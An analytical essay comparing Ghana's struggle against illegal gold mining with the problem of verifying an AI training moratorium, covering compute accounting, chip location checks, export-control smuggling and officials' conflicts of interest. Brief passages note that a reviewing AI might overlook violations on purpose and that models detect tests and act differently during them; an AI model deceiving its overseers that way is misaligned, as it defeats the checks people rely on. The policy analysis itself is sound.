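Companies could keep running existing models under a moratorium, so inspectors would have to check that the chips in a declared data centre were running those models for customers and not training new ones. Mine inspectors do not have an equivalent problem, because there are few legitimate reasons for an excavator to be in a riverbed.

One approach is compute accounting. The data centre keeps a record of what every chip did, and inspectors confirm enough of the record to show that the remaining time was too short for a forbidden training run. Suppose it has *N* chips, each performing *r* operations a second, and the inspection covers *t* seconds. If the ceiling is *C* and inspectors can't account for a share *u* of the chips' time, they can rule out a violation only if

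*u* < *C* / (*N r t*).

A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could leave 6% of the site's time each year unexplained, but under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ they could leave only 0.06%, or about five and a half hours of the whole site's work. A low ceiling therefore makes accounting difficult and satellite images less useful.

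Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. But a company won't hand its model to a foreign government, so the rerun would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted to keep secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Inspectors might also try to recognise training from measurements such as the chips' power use, without looking at the work itself. This is less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult when a well-funded government is trying to fool the inspectors.

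They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, while chips that answer questions mainly receive and send text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Companies could still serve customers but could not easily train one model across the whole site. The method needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to read anyone's code. However, a group of 128 H100s running at half speed could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. To enforce the MIRI ceiling, inspectors would need smaller groups or a further check.

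A secure processor attached to each chip could provide that check by taking snapshots of the chip's memory and comparing them with the declared work. The processor could destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but said that the vast majority of the methods in their report needed years of development. In June 2026, Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods that would need significant research before anyone could rely on them.

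Until these methods are ready, governments could let inspectors see every job a data centre runs, but this would expose commercial and perhaps military secrets. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, governments could switch off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would be easy to verify, but it would end the income from existing models and remove much of companies' reason to cooperate.

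### Whistleblowers and spies

None of these checks covers a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to work best for detecting secret projects. Both already exist, and they can reveal what people intend to do as well as what equipment they own.

An agreement could offer informants anonymity, money and a safe place to live. Scher models the payments on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI whistleblower in an authoritarian country would risk more than a career, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the whole family.

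The chance that someone talks rises quickly with the size of the project. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. These figures probably overstate the chance of exposure, because the organisers of a secret project would choose people they trusted and watch them. The Colombian mayors wouldn't confirm mines they knew about, even when asked directly.

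Intelligence services can look for unusual hiring, payments for chips, or well-known researchers who stop publishing. Scher thinks AI projects are harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Intelligence services can also report programmes that don't exist, as happened with Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in 2003. A false alarm about a secret AI project could lead a government to abandon a moratorium that its rival was keeping.

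Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to do at chemical plants. The CIA and NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, though scientists haven't established that these reliably detect lies. Scher would treat even weak signs of dishonesty as a reason to investigate further. Police could also run sting operations, pretending to recruit for a secret project to see who accepted. These methods would put some pressure on private researchers, but a government running its own secret project probably wouldn't let foreign agents use them on its staff.

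### Restricting research

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on training, because researchers may do much of the important work on paper or on a small computer. Scher cites an earlier analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the improved methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 of these chips without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

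Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most important improvements help much more at a large scale. So a secret research group would eventually want to test its ideas on more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. Someone who discovered a useful method on eight chips might still be years away from building a dangerous model with it.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce restrictions on research. Five, such as having leaders publicly tell their staff to comply, don't verify anything by themselves, though he thinks they would make violations less likely. The others range from search warrants to reviews of companies' training data. Many are meant for known AI companies.

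In these companies, inspectors could use AI to review code and experiment records and flag work that looked forbidden. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. The system would report only possible violations, so foreign inspectors wouldn't see the rest of the company's work. It would be hard to prove that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it. If the reviewing AI were untrustworthy, it might overlook violations on purpose.

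Companies could also register research plans in advance and submit results before publishing them. A company that registered a harmless project but ran a different one would find it hard to claim a misunderstanding. Some of the cheaper measures rely on honesty. For example, several employees from different divisions might have to sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way, as American executives must certify their company's accounts. Scher thinks this would do little against a highly competent violator.

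Inspectors can best connect research to training by reviewing the code of every training run on monitored chips. A researcher might discover a better training method in secret, but could not use it in a large data centre without showing it to the inspectors. While it stayed secret, the method would be useful only on chips that inspectors hadn't found, so hidden research would be less valuable even if nobody detected it.

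Inspectors could also look for warning signs by testing finished models. If a company's models kept improving while it was supposedly doing no research, inspectors would have reason to ask why. But they can test only models they have access to, and they can't yet predict accurately how much a given amount of training should improve a model. Models also increasingly detect tests, and may behave differently during them. Scher would therefore treat a surprising result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

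Scher's informal guess is that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level. Most researchers and investors would obey the law, and many would leave the field. The remaining effort might produce much less than 1–10% of the previous progress if it came from people working alone with a few chips, but it could produce more if it came from a well-funded government laboratory.

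This monitoring could itself do harm. A government with access to researchers' computers could use it to spy on critics or stop research it disliked, and inspectors might leak or steal company secrets. These risks are small for whistleblower programmes and large for software that records everything a researcher does. Reviewers could also misjudge harmless research and block it. If an agreement defines forbidden research more narrowly, inspectors have fewer people to watch, but researchers can more easily pass off dangerous work as something else.

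The methods that depend on people would be much less effective if AI systems did the research. There are relatively few human researchers, and inspectors can interview them and persuade their colleagues to talk. An AI researcher can be copied as often as the available chips allow. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer privacy objections, and inspectors could screen everything the models were asked to do in a declared data centre, but not in a secret one. Scher considers hidden data centres the greatest difficulty because, once AI can do most of the research, a secret project will need only chips and no longer experts as well.

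## Controlling equipment, chips and buyers

Finding every violator matters less if they all depend on something that only a few people sell. A chokepoint is an input, supplier or buyer that an activity needs and that few parties control. At a chokepoint, a government can watch a few dozen dealers instead of a million miners, and the dealers have offices, bank accounts and licences to lose.

A chokepoint is most likely to hold if there are few suppliers, users have no good substitute, and officials can trace the goods after the sale. Those who control it must also be willing to turn down business.

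### Excavators and mercury

Excavators look like a promising chokepoint for Ghana because the country imports them, each one has a serial number, and they are hard to hide. In 2025 the government began to restrict excavator imports and fit machines with trackers. Controlling excavators would also put pressure on the people who finance the mining. The Institute for Security Studies' *Illegal mining digs up multiple problems in Ghana* criticises earlier raids for arresting poor miners while missing the "sponsors" who buy the equipment and negotiate with chiefs for land.

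But builders and farmers need excavators too, so the government can't simply keep them out. Miners can also use the smaller chanfang instead, and in its 2026 raids NAIMOS found far more chanfangs than excavators. A chanfang moves less earth, so controlling excavators might reduce the damage even if the number of miners stayed the same.

Mercury is much harder to trace. Ghana passed a Mercury Law in 1989 but has since repealed it, according to Media Foundation for West Africa (2025). Ghana's current mining act lets small-scale miners buy the mercury they reasonably need from licensed dealers. The quantities are small enough to smuggle easily. In Brazil, miners used 185 tonnes of illegal mercury between 2018 and 2022, according to a study that Rodrigues (2026) cites in *O ouro ilegal já não é mais o mesmo* ("Illegal gold is no longer the same"). Mercury is so dense that all 185 tonnes would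 take up about 14 cubic metres, less than half of a small shipping container.

Miners can also do without mercury. Rodrigues, research director at the Brazilian think tank Instituto Escolhas, writes that some mines are already switching to other methods because they expect a ban. Controlling mercury can therefore make mining less poisonous, but probably won't stop it.

### How a 3% tax emptied the official market

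Miners can replace a machine or a chemical, but they still have to sell their gold. A government can try to make them sell to buyers it supervises, but miners will do so only if the official price, after tax and fees, is about as good as a smuggler's.

In Ghana, a 3% withholding tax on small-scale gold exports seems to have been enough to send most of the gold to smugglers. The finance minister later told parliament that official exports had fallen from over 1.6 million ounces in 2019 to under 100,000 by September 2021 (3news, *Govt has reduced withholding tax rate for sale of unprocessed gold*, 2021). *Sammy Gyamfi* (Adjei, 2026) gives a similar fall, from 39.3 tonnes in 2020 to 3.4 tonnes in 2021.

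At the 2021 price of about $1,800 an ounce, the tax on a kilogram of gold was about $1,700. A smuggler with ten kilograms, about half a litre of metal, could avoid $17,000 in tax, which is more than a plane ticket to Dubai costs. If a tax this small cut official exports by over 90%, smuggling must have been very cheap.

Reuters' *Ghana lost $11 billion to gold smuggling, links to UAE, report finds* (2025) dates the tax to 2019, but Adjei's source, the head of the state gold buyer, dates it to 2021. If 2019 is right, exports took surprisingly long to collapse. The pandemic may have delayed the collapse by grounding flights in 2020, since Reuters reports that smuggled gold mostly reaches Dubai by air. The pandemic also reduced output in 2020, according to African Mining Market's *Smuggling prompts Africa's biggest gold producer to rethink export tax*, but it is unlikely to explain the 91% fall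 in exports the following year.

In January 2022 the government halved the tax to 1.5% and stopped collecting it at the point of export. NorvanReports' *Reduction in withholding tax on unprocessed gold by small-scale miners* attributes a 550% increase in small-scale output to the cut. An increase of that size from 3.4 tonnes would bring output to about 22 tonnes, still a little over half the 2020 figure. Much of the increase was presumably gold that miners would previously have sold to smugglers, rather than extra production.

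Smuggling continued under the lower tax rate. The Swiss nonprofit Swissaid, in a report summarised by Reuters, estimated that 34 tonnes of gold went undeclared in 2023, about as much as Ghana's recorded small-scale output that year. It also found a 229-tonne gap over five years between Ghana's recorded exports and other countries' recorded imports from Ghana. The government abolished the tax in 2025.

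### GoldBod's purchases and losses

In March 2025, Ghana also passed a law making a state body, the Ghana Gold Board (GoldBod), the only legal exporter of small-scale gold. All existing trading licences lapsed, according to a statement by GoldBod (2025), and from the end of April foreigners could no longer trade gold on the local market. Licensed traders now buy from miners and sell to GoldBod, which has a 150-person taskforce to pursue smugglers.

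Official small-scale gold exports rose from 63 tonnes in 2024 to 104 tonnes in 2025, according to GoldBod (2026). In August 2026 GoldBod's head, Sammy Gyamfi, said exports over the previous year and a half totalled 170 tonnes, worth more than $17 billion (Ntow, 2026).

Three University of Ghana academics estimate that the increase in 2025 was 39.4 tonnes and think smugglers would "plausibly" have taken this gold before. They wrote their report, *The Macroeconomic Benefits of GoldBod* (Turkson, Dotse and Gyeke-Dako, 2026), for GoldBod itself. The figure is close to Swissaid's 34 undeclared tonnes, which supports their view. However, the IMF's *Ghana 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) still lists smuggling among the sector's problems. If smugglers still take a lot of gold, total mining must have grown, as we would expect at record prices. Ending the tax that same spring would also have brought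 in gold without any new agency.

To attract the gold, the central bank financed the purchases in 2025 at a loss equivalent to 15.3% of what it spent. About half of the loss came from converting the price into Ghanaian cedis at the rate used by exchange bureaus, which gave sellers more cedis per dollar than the official rate. Most of the rest came from fees, testing and traders' margins. According to GoldBod, Gyamfi has defended the policy by saying that it was never meant to make a profit and that the central bank paid close to the world price to compete with smugglers.

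The total loss was $1.7 billion, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ghana's gold-buying scheme lost $1.7bn propping up reserves in 2025, IMF says*, though part of it reflected accounting effects. Even if smugglers would otherwise have taken all 39.4 extra tonnes, the scheme lost about $43 million for each tonne it kept from them, or some 40% of the gold's value. Ghana also got foreign currency it badly needed, so the loss paid for more than enforcement. GoldBod has since taken over the purchases and is supposed to cut costs to 5%.

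Even a generous official price may not draw sellers away from the black market. An unlicensed buyer near Kumasi told The Reporters' Collective's *Destination India* that the black market paid nearly 20% more. That is one man's estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with an official price close to the world price. Licensed traders may pass on much less than GoldBod pays them, or some illegal buyers may overpay to launder money.

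GoldBod also buys gold from illegal mines, which is the more serious problem for the rivers. In September 2025 President Mahama said that whether gold came from legal or illegal sources, Ghana should "get the benefit of it". The Reporters' Collective and its partners compared satellite images of the south-west with official maps and found that 77.4% of the mining they identified was outside any concession. One village buyer told them he bought gold from 10 to 20 miners a week and didn't ask where it came from.

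GoldBod could refuse gold without proof of origin, but much of it would then go back to smugglers. So far, the government has used its control of the trade to earn foreign currency, not to stop illegal mining. GhanaWeb (2025) reported that Gyamfi had promised a system that would trace every gram to its mine by the end of 2026. The system's value will depend on whether anyone checks what sellers enter, since, according to GhanaWeb, GoldBod was already investigating whether some licensed traders had helped unlicensed ones.

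### Brazil changed its rules for gold buyers twice

Brazil offers better evidence that controlling buyers can affect mining itself. Only certain financial firms may buy gold from its small-scale miners. Before 2013, buyers and sellers had to report suspicious deals. A law passed that year let buyers assume a miner's documents were genuine, so they were no longer liable if the gold turned out to be illegal. Miners could then claim that gold from a forbidden area came from a permitted site elsewhere.

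*A Tale of Gold and Blood* (Pereira and Pucci, 2024) measured what happened next in the Brazilian Amazon. The researchers compared municipalities with gold deposits under Indigenous lands or conservation areas, where mining is illegal, with other municipalities, before and after the change. They found from deforestation data that illegal mining increased. In the municipalities most exposed to it, there were almost eleven additional homicides per 100,000 people, an increase of roughly 30%. They attribute the violence to disputes over illegal deposits, and did not find the same pattern for other valuable minerals. A price boom can't explain the increase, because gold became cheaper in 2013 and stayed cheaper for several years.

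Brazil reversed course in 2023. The tax authority replaced paper sales records with electronic invoices in March, and in April the Supreme Court suspended the rule that protected buyers. Small-scale miners' declared output fell from 30.8 tonnes in 2022 to 16.8 in 2023 and 5.3 in 2024. It was only 5.8 tonnes in 2025, despite a much higher gold price.

Some miners switched to smuggling, which lowers declared output even if they mine as much as before. Repórter Brasil's *Expansion of mining in indigenous lands raises concerns about new methods* (2024) quotes a federal police expert who saw illegal gold shift to sales without any documents. Rodrigues reports that the gold now leaves through Venezuela instead of the main airports.

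But the forest data suggest that mining fell too. The area covered by satellite alerts for mining in the Amazon dropped from more than 83 km² in the first half of 2021 to about 30 km² in the second half of 2025, according to *Boletim do Ouro* (Rajão, Andrade and colleagues, 2026). The remaining illegal mining shifted towards Indigenous lands, and clearing began to increase again in 2025.

The police and environmental agencies also carried out thousands of raids from 2023, so the new rules can't be the only reason illegal mining fell. Rodrigues argues that the raids and the rules reinforced each other. Gold buyers had informally financed machines and new mines, and once they could no longer launder the gold, there was less money to replace what the police had destroyed. In Ghana, where sponsors also pay for the equipment, raids might work better if the government also stopped the sponsors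 from selling their gold. Illegal mining rose when Brazil loosened its rules for buyers and fell when it tightened them, which strengthens the case for such rules.

Laundering hasn't disappeared. Greenpeace Brazil's *Gold Laundering in the Amazon* (2026) examined 98 suspicious permits under which 25.3 tonnes of gold were declared between 2018 and March 2026. It attributes nearly half of that gold to "ghost" mines, where satellite images and flights showed no digging to match the declarations. One permit covered about a hectare of intact forest that had supposedly yielded 777 kilograms. Most of the examples date from before the reform, but 35 kilograms were declared from another forested site in 2025.

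### Who controls the AI supply chain

AI chips are a much better chokepoint than anything in gold mining. Factories print the finest circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only one company makes. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits next to the processor.

| Step | Main suppliers | Possible way around them |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older machines, at higher cost and with weaker chips |
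| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Stockpiles, Chinese memory |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (mainly Taiwan) | China's SMIC, with older machines |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | Huawei |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Smaller or foreign providers |

Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories can make them. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a rogue company couldn't build its own supply. China might eventually do so, since it already makes AI chips without EUV machines and is trying to develop EUV machines of its own. Under a joint moratorium, the Chinese government would have to police its chip factories and let others check that it was doing so.

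Controlling the factories would not restrict chips that have already left them, just as a ban on importing excavators would not remove the ones already in the riverbeds. The companies and governments in the table would also lose a lot of money. If a moratorium reduced demand for chips, TSMC and Nvidia would lose some of their best customers, so their governments would come under pressure to relax it.

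### What US export controls have stopped

The nearest real test is the US attempt since October 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China. These controls are harder to enforce than a joint moratorium in one way, because the Chinese government opposes them and has no reason to help catch smugglers.

The first rules limited how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. After the US restricted those too in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. A limit defined by a few technical numbers gives designers an incentive to build the best product just below it.

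American policy has also changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, but the Trump administration dropped it in May. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The Commerce Department changed its licensing rules accordingly in January 2026. The US then stood to earn money from a trade it had set out to restrict, as Ghana did with GoldBod.

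Smugglers have supplied China with chips that the rules still prohibited. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggled chips leave few formal records. Barnett notes that the shortage of records also makes the chips hard for financial investigators to find.

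Even the low figure would be alarming for an AI moratorium. A developer that gathered 10,000 H100s in one place and ran them at half speed would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. With 140,000, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days. Smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, so these are upper limits on what any one buyer could do.

Prosecutors have brought cases against some large networks. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 4% of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a single year. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company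 that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The prosecutors alleged that the group used dummy servers to deceive auditors.

If those allegations are true, a single network could account for a large share of all smuggled chips. Gold smuggling is probably more dispersed, since anyone can carry a kilogram to Togo by bus. Catching one big chip smuggler should therefore reduce smuggling more than catching one gold smuggler. But the auditors in the New York case were supposed to be checking on the servers, and many of the chips could have been running for a year before anyone brought charges.

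The controls seem to have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, which is enough if the aim is to slow Chinese companies down. But enforcing a moratorium with a low ceiling would require stopping almost every large shipment.

### Chips that report their location

The location checks described earlier could also expose smuggling. If chips responded to signals from known servers, an exporter could find out within days that a shipment for Malaysia had gone somewhere else. Gold can't be tracked this way because a smuggler can melt it together with gold from another mine.

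In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on export-controlled chips. Nvidia has since developed software that customers can use to locate their own chips, but installing it is voluntary. The company opposes any built-in way to switch chips off remotely, arguing that hackers could exploit it. In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or shutdown functions, and buyers who fear such functions may prefer Huawei's chips.

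The simplest way to defeat a location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken or in storage. The check works only if a failure to respond has consequences, such as a visit from an inspector or a halt to further sales to that customer.

Suppose a company buys 10,000 H100s and inspectors let 2% of them stop reporting, because some hardware always fails. The company could divert 200 chips without raising an alarm, and at half their peak speed those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. Inspectors could close this loophole by demanding to see every broken chip, which is tedious but not technically difficult.

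Location checks also can't cover rented chips. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving a chip across a border, and the US export rules were written mainly for goods that cross borders. The cloud provider would have to verify who its customers were and what they were training, using the kind of data-centre monitoring described earlier.

### Customers, payments and investors

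Gold buyers are a useful point of control because miners earn nothing until they sell their gold. An AI company also needs customers to cover its costs, and it reaches many of them through a few cloud platforms, app stores and payment networks. If governments ordered these businesses to stop serving anyone who sells a forbidden model, the model would lose most of its market in the countries that took part.

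This would mainly stop open sales. Customers see only a model's answers, so a company could run an illegal model under the name of a legal one, much as Brazilian traders attributed gold from Indigenous lands to a permit for an area where the forest was untouched. The company could also use the illegal model only internally, whereas a miner has no comparable use for his gold.

Investors may be a better target than customers. A large training project needs money long before it earns any, and Brazil's experience suggests that an illegal industry shrinks when its financiers withdraw. Banks and pension funds would probably avoid an AI project that could send their managers to prison. But a large company could use its own cash to buy enough chips for a run well above the MIRI ceiling, and the small clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored would cost far less.

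A government needs neither customers nor outside investors, but it still needs chips. Many countries can't make advanced chips, so restricting the supply would be a real obstacle for them. It would do little to stop the United States or China from using what they already control, since the United States has most of the large data centres and China has its own chip factories.

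## Enforcers who profit from the banned activity

A government can't enforce a ban if its own officials want the activity to continue. In *Small-scale mining, environmental destruction and democracy capture*, Botchwey and Crawford (2025) found that Ghanaian politicians and officials took part in the mining they were supposed to stop, and they argue that this is why the country's campaign against galamsey failed between 2017 and 2024. They call this "democracy capture", meaning a political elite and its business partners use democratic institutions to enrich themselves. Part of the motive was electoral, since illegal gold helped pay for Ghana's close and increasingly expensive elections.

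### The leaked report, the film and the missing excavators

Botchwey and Crawford interviewed miners, residents and people harmed by the mining in communities in the west and centre of the country, then reviewed official reports, research and news coverage. The case against senior figures probably rests more on the documents and scandals than on the interviews, since villagers who may know who pays the local police are unlikely to know what happens in the president's office.

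The most damaging document was a 2021 report by Kwabena Frimpong-Boateng, the environment minister who had chaired the government's committee on illegal mining. It leaked in April 2023. According to the two researchers' article in allAfrica, the report described senior officials and members of the ruling party taking part in illegal mining during the ban. Some officials tried to discredit it. Frimpong-Boateng had a motive to blame others because his committee had failed, but he was also accusing members of his own party.

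The committee's secretary, Charles Bissue, had already appeared in a 2019 undercover film by the journalist Anas Aremeyaw Anas. Prosecutors say Bissue took GH¢35,000 from a man posing as a mining company's representative and issued fraudulent permits in return, according to MyJoyOnline. The Office of the Special Prosecutor's *Charles Bissue* (2025) lists nine charges against him. Opemsuo's *OSP Denies Entering Nolle Prosequi in Charles Bissue Case* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a court in Accra ordered the trial to continue, although another court had revoked the Special Prosecutor's power to prosecute.

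Crawford and Botchwey treat the slow case as a sign that the party protected its members. Bissue caused some of the delay himself by suing to block his arrest, and he lost the last of those suits only in November 2024. Still, prosecutors didn't charge him until April 2025, after his party had lost power.

Excavators that soldiers had seized from illegal mines also went missing. The Office of the Special Prosecutor's *Illegal Mining* lists an unfinished investigation into how the committee handled excavators, vehicles and gold nuggets. Crawford and Botchwey write that soldiers and police could sell confiscated machines and take bribes to protect mines.

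Bribery undermines the deterrence described earlier. If a miner can keep a season's profit of $2,000 by paying an officer $500, mining is still profitable even if the police catch every miner. A longer prison sentence may only let the officer demand a larger bribe.

### Both main parties

The scandals so far involved Akufo-Addo's New Patriotic Party (NPP), but Crawford and Botchwey think the problem extends to its rival, Mahama's National Democratic Congress (NDC). Events since Mahama returned to office in 2025 support their view.

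In March 2025 armed National Security officers stormed an underground mine at Apinto, in the west, and drove out the company that ran it. A group led by an NDC activist took over, according to The Fourth Estate's *NDC boys rack up GH¢5 million in unpaid electricity bills* (2026). The ministry revoked the company's licence that October, and the Minerals Commission says it hasn't given the site to anyone else.

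The electricity company cut off the mine but restored the power after the local NDC member of parliament asked it to. He wrote that National Security had put him in charge of the site and that the operators would pay. He has since denied that his letter enabled illegal mining. By April 2026 the operators owed nearly GH¢5 million, and armed guards were keeping the electricity company's staff away. The mine's electricity use, worth more than GH¢813,000 in March alone, made it easy to detect.

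Local party leaders justified the takeover by saying that the NPP had earlier used its influence to take the mine from another company. The Fourth Estate found no evidence that the other company had ever held the necessary lease. But if the leaders' claim is true, both parties have used the state to decide who gets the gold.

The district assembly of Amansie Central, in the Ashanti Region, went further and charged illegal miners a fee. In early 2026 an undercover JoyNews documentary reported that miners paid GH¢6,000 a year for each chanfang, a machine that Ghana bans. The fee is worth less than a fifth of an ounce of gold at today's price. The district's chief executive admitted on a recording that he had authorised the stickers that served as proof of payment, according to MyJoyOnline.

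The assembly denied creating a "galamsey tax". According to MyJoyOnline's *Amansie Central Assembly denies creating galamsey tax* (2026), it said it had long collected fees from operators of earth-moving equipment. The article traces the practice to 2008. That defence makes things worse in one respect, because it means the fees continued under both parties. The assembly's presiding member then said the security services knew about "the fees we are taking from the illegal miners", according to MyJoyOnline. Mahama ordered an investigation.

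### Other explanations for Ghana's failure

Corrupt officials may not have been the main cause. Many miners are poor, and a high gold price would tempt them to mine whether or not anyone protected them. The price explains much of the recent surge, but it was almost the same in 2018 as in 2017, so it can't explain why recorded output reached a new high during the ban.

Hilson and Maconachie agree that local politicians, police officers and chiefs take bribes, but they put more weight on what the state gains. The state bought illegal gold, which gave it a reason to keep the miners in business until foreign buyers moved in. It also earned $369.3 million from mining in 2016, mostly from large companies. Around the time Operation Vanguard began, the lands minister announced that soldiers would protect some of those companies' sites. By Hilson and Maconachie's figures, licences for exploration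 and large-scale mining cover about a quarter of Ghana's land.

They also suspect that the government wanted to impress foreign donors. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, committed $8.7 million to a project on pollution from small-scale mining and electronic waste. But the wider programme won approval on 1 May 2017, about a month after the ban began, so most of the planning must have happened before the ban.

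A third account concerns votes. Abdulai, Buur and Stacey (2025), in *Party political campaigning and the illegal extraction of gold in Ghana*, point out that many illegal miners live in constituencies that either party could win. A government that closes their pits may lose the next election, which gives it a reason not to enforce the ban even if no official has taken a bribe. They also find that military raids have helped people in the ruling party take over the profits from illegal mining.

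Researchers could test these accounts by comparing a satellite map of illegal mines with records of raids and mine ownership. If officials protect their friends, raids should miss well-connected mines that are as visible as the others. If votes matter most, raids should be rarer in closely fought constituencies, and rarer still before elections. Hilson and Maconachie's account predicts more raids on land that large companies want. If poverty and the gold price are enough to explain the failure, miners should return equally quickly whoever owns the site.

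No one seems to have published such a comparison. The takeover at Apinto fits the first account best, because the mine changed hands when the government changed. But one mine is weak evidence about a million miners, and the explanations are compatible. People mine because they are poor, and a high gold price gives them more money for bribes.

### When Colombian towns lost their royalties

Colombia offers better evidence that officials' incentives affect mining. A reform there cut mining municipalities' share of royalties from 55% to 10%, according to PDEL's *Local Incentives and Illegal Mining*. Illegal mines pay no royalties, so before the reform a mayor who tolerated one gave up a good deal of income for the town.

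A simple model shows why the reform could matter. Let *R* be the royalties a mine would pay if it were legal, *s* the municipality's share, and *v* the value the mayor puts on a dollar for the town compared with a dollar for himself. Let *F* be the punishment he expects for taking a bribe. The smallest bribe he will accept is

*b* = *v s R* + *F*.

Suppose *R* is $100,000, *v* is 0.2 and *F* is $5,000. The reform then lowers the smallest acceptable bribe from $16,000 to $7,000. A miner who gains $10,000 by staying illegal would pay $7,000 but not $16,000.

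Saavedra and Romero's 2017 working paper, *Local incentives and national tax evasion*, uses satellite images to compare the change in illegal mining in Colombia with the change in Peru over the same period. It estimates that the reform raised illegal mining by 4.47 percentage points as a share of the total mined area. This estimate assumes that, without the reform, illegal mining would have followed the same trend in both countries. The 2021 journal version also finds that the reform increased illegal mining.

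The increase is close in size to the net drop of five or six points that Saavedra later achieved by sending letters to officials, although the two studies measured mining differently. Mayors may have taken more bribes, or they may have stopped checking mines when their towns had little to gain. Either way, a legal change in who received the royalties seems to have weakened enforcement.

Amansie Central has less incentive to enforce the law than the Colombian towns do. The Colombian reform reduced what mayors gained from enforcement, but the Ghanaian district loses GH¢6,000 a year for every chanfang it removes.

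### Raids that local officials don't know about

Ghana's current task force, NAIMOS, has responded by not telling district chief executives about raids in advance, because they might leak the information, according to The Rio Times' *Ghana Says Mine Raids Bypass Local Officials* (2026). The government is therefore withholding its plans from officials the president appointed.

Even if secrecy stops local officials from warning miners, a minister or a general can still order the task force to leave a mine alone. Politicians may also still worry about losing votes over enforcement. On 11 November 2026, six people reportedly died in Manso Keniago, in the Ashanti Region, in a clash with NAIMOS personnel who were moving seized excavators. NAIMOS said an armed mob had attacked its team. Residents said they had objected because the machines were damaging the road.

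The regional minister, Frank Amoakohene, called for a review of NAIMOS "before they send NDC back to opposition", according to Graphic Online's *NAIMOS and their operations must be reviewed* (2026). He openly gave an electoral reason for the review, although six deaths are a good reason for one. A politician who wants fewer raids to protect his party's vote isn't corrupt in the ordinary sense, and an anti-corruption prosecutor can do nothing about it.

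### What governments gain from AI

An AI moratorium would probably face this open kind of conflict of interest before it faced bribery, because governments already have their own reasons to want stronger AI and there are no moratorium inspectors to bribe yet.

The governments that would enforce a moratorium are also customers of the AI companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The military's growing reliance on the models matters more than the money, since a company like Anthropic now takes in that much in about a day. If a moratorium left existing models in use, the military would lose nothing immediately, but generals would still have to give up the next version while worrying that a rival was secretly building it.

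Some governments also invest in AI and chip companies. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and arranged to collect a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round for Anthropic that September. If a moratorium reduced the value of these investments, the governments enforcing it would share the loss. They would also lose tax revenue, and their voters might lose retirement savings.

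The United States and China are also competitors, which is partly why President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Ghana's government officially opposes illegal mining, even if a corrupt official privately wants it to continue, whereas a government's official AI policy may be to build the most capable system first.

AI companies can reinforce these incentives with political spending. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

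Barnett, whose institute wants a moratorium, expects companies to lobby against one because their leaders believe in advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. He also notes that an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. He still considers company influence reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model.

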